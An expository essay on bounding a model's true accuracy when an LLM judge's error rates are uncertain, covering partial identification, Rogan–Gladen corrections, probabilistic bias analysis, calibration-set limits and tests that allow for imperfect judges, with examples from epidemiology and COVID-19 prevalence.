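Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, asked what analysts can learn if they know only that at most a share λ of the records is wrong. An earlier version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), shows that if the recorded share is Q and the errors can fall anywhere, the true share is between Q − λ and Q + λ. Suppose a judge passes 66% of answers and at most 20% of its marks are wrong. The true accuracy is then between 46%, if 20% of the marks are undeserved passes, and 86%, if 20% are undeserved fails.

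The range is narrower if errors occur at random, regardless of the true mark. For example, a software fault might overwrite 20 of every 100 marks, leaving the other 80 as a fair sample. If the fault wrote only passes, 46 of the 80 remaining marks are passes (57.5%). If it wrote only fails, 66 of the 80 are passes (82.5%). A judge's mistakes rarely fit this model because they depend on the answers.

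Statisticians often handle bad data with a robust estimator, which gives a single figure that a few bad records cannot move far. Horowitz and Manski object that there is no clear reason to estimate a single figure when the data cannot determine it, and that estimating the ends of the range is more natural.

*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) uses more detailed knowledge of the errors. Molinari considers every matrix of misclassification probabilities that fits what the analyst knows, and collects all the true distributions that these matrices allow. The usual correction inverts a single matrix. The paper applies the method to survey data on pension plans.

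Suppose the investigators in the drinking study know only that between 20% and 40% of heavy drinkers call themselves moderate, whether or not they later fall ill, and that everyone else answers accurately. The true risk among moderate drinkers is 28% if the figure is 20%, and 6% if it is 40%. Light drinkers have a risk of 10%, so the investigators can't tell whether moderate drinking is more dangerous than light drinking. They do know that the recorded risk of 36% for moderate drinkers is too high.

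### The range for a judge

For a judge with a raw score of 66%, suppose that sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8. Putting the four extreme combinations into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives these true accuracies:

| | Specificity 0.6 | Specificity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.85 | 58% | 71% |
| Sensitivity 0.95 | 47% | 61% |

The true accuracy is therefore between 47% and 71%. The lower end comes from the most lenient judge within the limits, which passes nearly all correct answers and many incorrect ones, so the raw score overstates the model's accuracy. The upper end comes from the strictest judge. No other combination within the limits gives a more extreme result, because the corrected score always falls as the assumed sensitivity increases and rises as the assumed specificity increases.

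The width of the range is roughly

[θ × (width of the limits on q1) + (1 − θ) × (width of the limits on q0)] / J

so a weak judge widens it even if the evaluator knows the error rates just as precisely. Here are three judges grading a model with a true accuracy of 60%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J at the midpoint | Raw score | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85–0.95 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.60 | 66% | 47–71% |
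| 0.70–0.80 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.30 | 63% | 32–80% |
| 0.60–0.70 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.15 | 59% | 0–95% |

These ranges are calculated as if the raw score were exact, so more test answers would not narrow them. If the raw score comes from only 1,000 answers, applying the same calculation to both ends of its confidence interval widens the first range to 42–75%.

### When overlapping ranges still settle a ranking

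Suppose the first judge gives model A 66% and model B 60%. A's true accuracy is then between 47% and 71%, and B's is between 36% and 62%. These ranges overlap, but if the judge has the same error rates for both models, A can't be at the bottom of its range while B is at the top, because those extremes require different error rates. A's true lead is then the raw lead of 6 points divided by J. Since J is between 0.45 and 0.75, A leads by 8 to 13 points.

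If the judge's error rates can differ between the models within the same limits, the true difference could range from a 14-point lead for B to a 34-point lead for A. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* treats shared error rates as an extra assumption, suitable only when the errors are plausibly stable across groups.

If two models are equally accurate, their raw scores differ by a weighted average of the differences between the models in the judge's two error rates. If neither rate differs by more than 5 points, the raw scores can't differ by more than 5 points either, so a raw lead of 6 points means the leading model is more accurate (provided J is positive). This requirement is much weaker than equal rates, but real judges can violate it. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge's sensitivity differed by 24 points between two models.

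### A distribution instead of a range

Epidemiologists usually handle uncertain error rates with quantitative bias analysis. In the simplest form, the analyst picks values for sensitivity and specificity and corrects the result, or looks for the values at which the conclusion would change (a tipping-point analysis). Probabilistic bias analysis, which Johnson and colleagues used, puts a probability distribution on the rates. In the Monte Carlo version, the analyst draws thousands of pairs of rates at random, corrects the result with each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the corrected results. Even simple versions are rare. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review which found that 44% of 565 medical studies mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it.

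For the judge with a raw score of 66%, suppose every sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.95 is equally likely, and so is every specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. The analyst must still decide how the two rates go together:

| Assumption about the rates | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50–69% |
| A judge with higher sensitivity also has higher specificity | 58–61% |
| A judge with higher sensitivity has lower specificity | 48–70% |
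| Limits only, no distribution | 47–71% |

The second and third rows assume a perfect relationship between the rates. The second might suit an evaluator who is unsure how capable the judge is, and the third might suit an evaluator who is unsure how lenient it is. The interval is 3 points wide in one case and 22 in the other, although the limits on each rate are the same. Bounds require a judgment only about the limits. A distribution also requires judgments about which values within those limits are likely and how the rates are related, but it can show that the extremes are improbable. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, call it highly conservative to combine the lowest and highest ends of the confidence intervals from several scenarios, because this pairs the most extreme scenario with the most extreme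 random error. The range of 42–75% above was built this way.

Gustafson and McCandless's main example is a study in which 347 of 367 patients with pancreatic cancer drank coffee, compared with 555 of 643 other patients. The odds ratio was 2.75, with an interval from 1.66 to 4.55. They assumed that the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both groups, and gave each rate a distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a 5% chance of being below 0.75. The interval then ran from 1.99 to 75.1.

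This analysis was Bayesian, so the data could also change the distribution of the error rates. Except by chance, a recorded share can't be higher than the sensitivity or lower than one minus the specificity. Since 95% of the cancer patients reported drinking coffee, the sensitivity is unlikely to be much below 95%. A Bayesian analysis therefore gives little weight to low sensitivities, while a Monte Carlo analysis keeps drawing them.

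Bounds would be even less informative at the upper end. If the sensitivity could be as low as 94.6%, every cancer patient might have been a coffee drinker, and the odds ratio would have no upper limit. The figure of 75.1 therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Gustafson and McCandless add that later research largely refuted the link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. The correction for misclassification made a probably false association look stronger because it addressed only one possible source of bias.

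### Limits from a calibration set

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows how little a panel's marks reveal about true accuracy without limits on the judges' error rates. Even if we assume that the judges are at least as likely to pass a correct answer as an incorrect one, the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the judges might pass both equally often. The paper also proves that, without stronger assumptions, any method that always gives a single interval valid at the 95% level must give the full interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

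Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, written a and b, are enough to narrow the range:

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

If sensitivity is at least 0.85 and specificity is at least 0.6, a raw score of 66% means the true score is between 43% and 78%. The lower end assumes perfect sensitivity, and the upper end assumes perfect specificity. This range holds however strongly the judges' mistakes are correlated.

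The paper applies this to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had labelled 65% toxic. Here sensitivity is the share of toxic responses that a model flags. The minimum values in the first four rows are the rates observed in the same 1,000 responses:

| Marks used | Possible share of toxic responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude 2 | 15.6–78.9% |
| Number of votes from the three models | 34.8–73.1% |
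| GPT-4, with minimum rates that allow for sampling error | 46.8–74.4% |

GPT-4's range lies inside the other two models' ranges, so adding their marks doesn't narrow it, and neither does using the full pattern of which models flagged which responses. Recording only the number of votes loses information, because it treats a vote from Claude 2, which caught 35% of toxic responses, the same as a vote from GPT-4, which caught 80%. For another 28,194 responses, only the number of votes was available, and the range was 55–100%.

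These ranges are wider than necessary because the method sets no upper limits on sensitivity and specificity. The experts' 1,000 labels also show that both rates are well below 1 for GPT-4. Adding upper confidence limits for them would narrow the last range in the table to about 59–71%. A fully careful analysis would estimate the limits from one set of responses and apply them to another.

A graded score can narrow the range too. In a simulation, one model answered the same question about each item under five prompts, and the item's score was the share of prompts on which the model answered yes. The true share of positive items was 65%. Assuming that the average score was at least 0.7 for positive items and at most 0.3 for negative ones, the overall average alone put the true share between 38% and 81%. Using the whole distribution of scores narrowed this range to 48–78%. The distribution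 ruled out 80%, for instance, because that many positive items would have to include so many with low scores that their average could not reach 0.7.

### Tests and estimates that allow for a bad judge

A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit, say 25%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test this with many judge marks and a small set of human labels. They first calculate what share of answers the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit. With a 25% limit, a judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers would flag 30% of answers. They then lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge, so that a model at the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing.

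By Feng and colleagues' formula, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge marks, the threshold falls from 30% to about 25%. A model then needs a true failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance of passing. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, 24% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing them exactly the "Oracle Gap". A test that used only the 100 human labels would require 18%, so this judge barely helps. With a judge that flags only 70% of failures, the required rate would be about 14%, and the evaluator would do better using the human labels alone.

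In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the test kept wrongful certifications near the intended 5%. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the models that deserved it, but still fewer than a test with known error rates. The 5% guarantee is approximate, and its error shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. The most serious kinds of failure usually are rare.

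*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead uses limits on the judge's error rates to make a single estimate less variable when there are few human labels. It uses maximum likelihood but keeps each error rate within an interval. These intervals are calculated from the same human labels, and each should contain the true rate with 75% probability. On toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Setting separate intervals for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

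The method is designed to reduce noise by allowing some bias. If the intervals are accurate, each misses the true rate a quarter of the time, so at least one of the two is wrong in nearly half of all studies. These misses do little harm in small samples, where noise is the larger problem, and the intervals shrink towards the true rates as the number of labels grows.

### When the limits are wrong

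Limits that don't adapt to the data are more dangerous. The paper on boundedly bad judges proves that if the analyst fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting bias. When failures are rare, errors in the assumed share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags matter most. For a model that fails 5% of the time, a small error in this rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the share of failures that the judge catches.

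A range can also miss the true score if the assumed limits on the error rates are wrong. Suppose the judge with a raw score of 66% has a sensitivity of 0.9, as expected, but a specificity of 0.5, just outside the assumed limits of 0.6 and 0.8. The true accuracy is then 40%, but the reported range is still 47–71%. Although this range is wide, it excludes the true value, as some of Johnson and colleagues' intervals did.

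An analyst can also build the answer into the bounds by restricting the wrong quantity. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, criticises an early COVID-19 analysis by Manski and Molinari, who assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. If 10% of tests were positive, this implied that 19% to 46% of the people tested were infected. It also implied that the test detected only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low. Even if every test had been negative, the assumption would have put the infected share at 10% or more. Stoye instead assumed a sensitivity between 0.7 and 0.95 and perfect specificity, which gives 10.5% to 14.3%. An evaluator who assumes that at least a tenth of failed answers are correct makes the same kind of mistake, because the assumption rules out a very low accuracy before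 the judge has marked anything.

The data sometimes show that the assumed limits on sensitivity or specificity are wrong. A judge with a specificity of at most 0.8 and a sensitivity of at most 0.95 should pass between 20% and 95% of answers, whatever the model's accuracy. If it passes 10% of a large test, no true accuracy is consistent with that result, so at least one limit must be wrong. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* turns this check into a statistical test, which could detect that a judge has become less reliable on new material. But a score of 66% would not reveal a problem even when the specificity is 0.5.

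*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the same logic to disagreements between judges. If two judges give different verdicts on the same answer, they can't both be right. The method checks every possible count of each kind of item in the unknown answer key, and raises an alarm if none of them allows all the judges to meet a required standard. It doesn't assume independence, and a correct calculation can't produce a false alarm if the test has a true answer key.

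In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers judged 25 contests between AI models as "A", "B" or "tie". Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both have been right more than half the time on every kind of contest, but the published counts don't support this. If A really won six contests, B won 14 and five were ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 83%, 71% and 100% of them respectively, and the panel on 67%, 100% and 60%. The counts do show that the two made at least nine mistakes between them, because they disagreed on nine contests, so at least one of them was wrong five times or more.

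The method can't identify which judge is at fault, and it can't detect mistakes that the judges share.

### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

The obvious objection is that someone who has to choose a model can do little with "between 47% and 71%". An evaluator who reports this may lose readers to one who reports 60%, even if both have the same evidence. The reply is that the precision has to come from somewhere. For a raw score of 66%, different assumptions give:

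| What the evaluator assumes about the judge | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% |
| At most 20% of its marks are wrong | 46–86% |
| Sensitivity at least 0.85, specificity at least 0.6 | 43–78% |
| Sensitivity 0.85–0.95, specificity 0.6–0.8 | 47–71% |
| Sensitivity exactly 0.9, specificity exactly 0.7 | 60% |

The marks are the same in every row, and only the assumption changes. An evaluator who can't defend the assumption in the last row can't conclude that the accuracy is 60%. Reporting several rows lets readers use the one whose assumption they find credible.

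A wide range can still settle a decision. If a company needs a model that is right at least 40% of the time, this one qualifies, and if it needs 75%, this one doesn't. Only requirements between 47% and 71% leave the question open. In bounding COVID-19 infection rates, Stoye assumed only that the test's sensitivity was within a given range and that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as others. By mid-April 2020, this was enough to show that Italy's infection fatality rate was well above that of influenza, when many people were speculating that the two were similar.

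When the range doesn't settle the decision, it can still show which measurement would help most. Knowing that the judge's sensitivity was exactly 0.9 would narrow the range from 47–71% to 52–66%, while knowing that its specificity was exactly 0.7 would narrow it to 55–65%. The evaluator should therefore start with specificity, by having experts find and label more incorrect answers, including ones that the judge passed.
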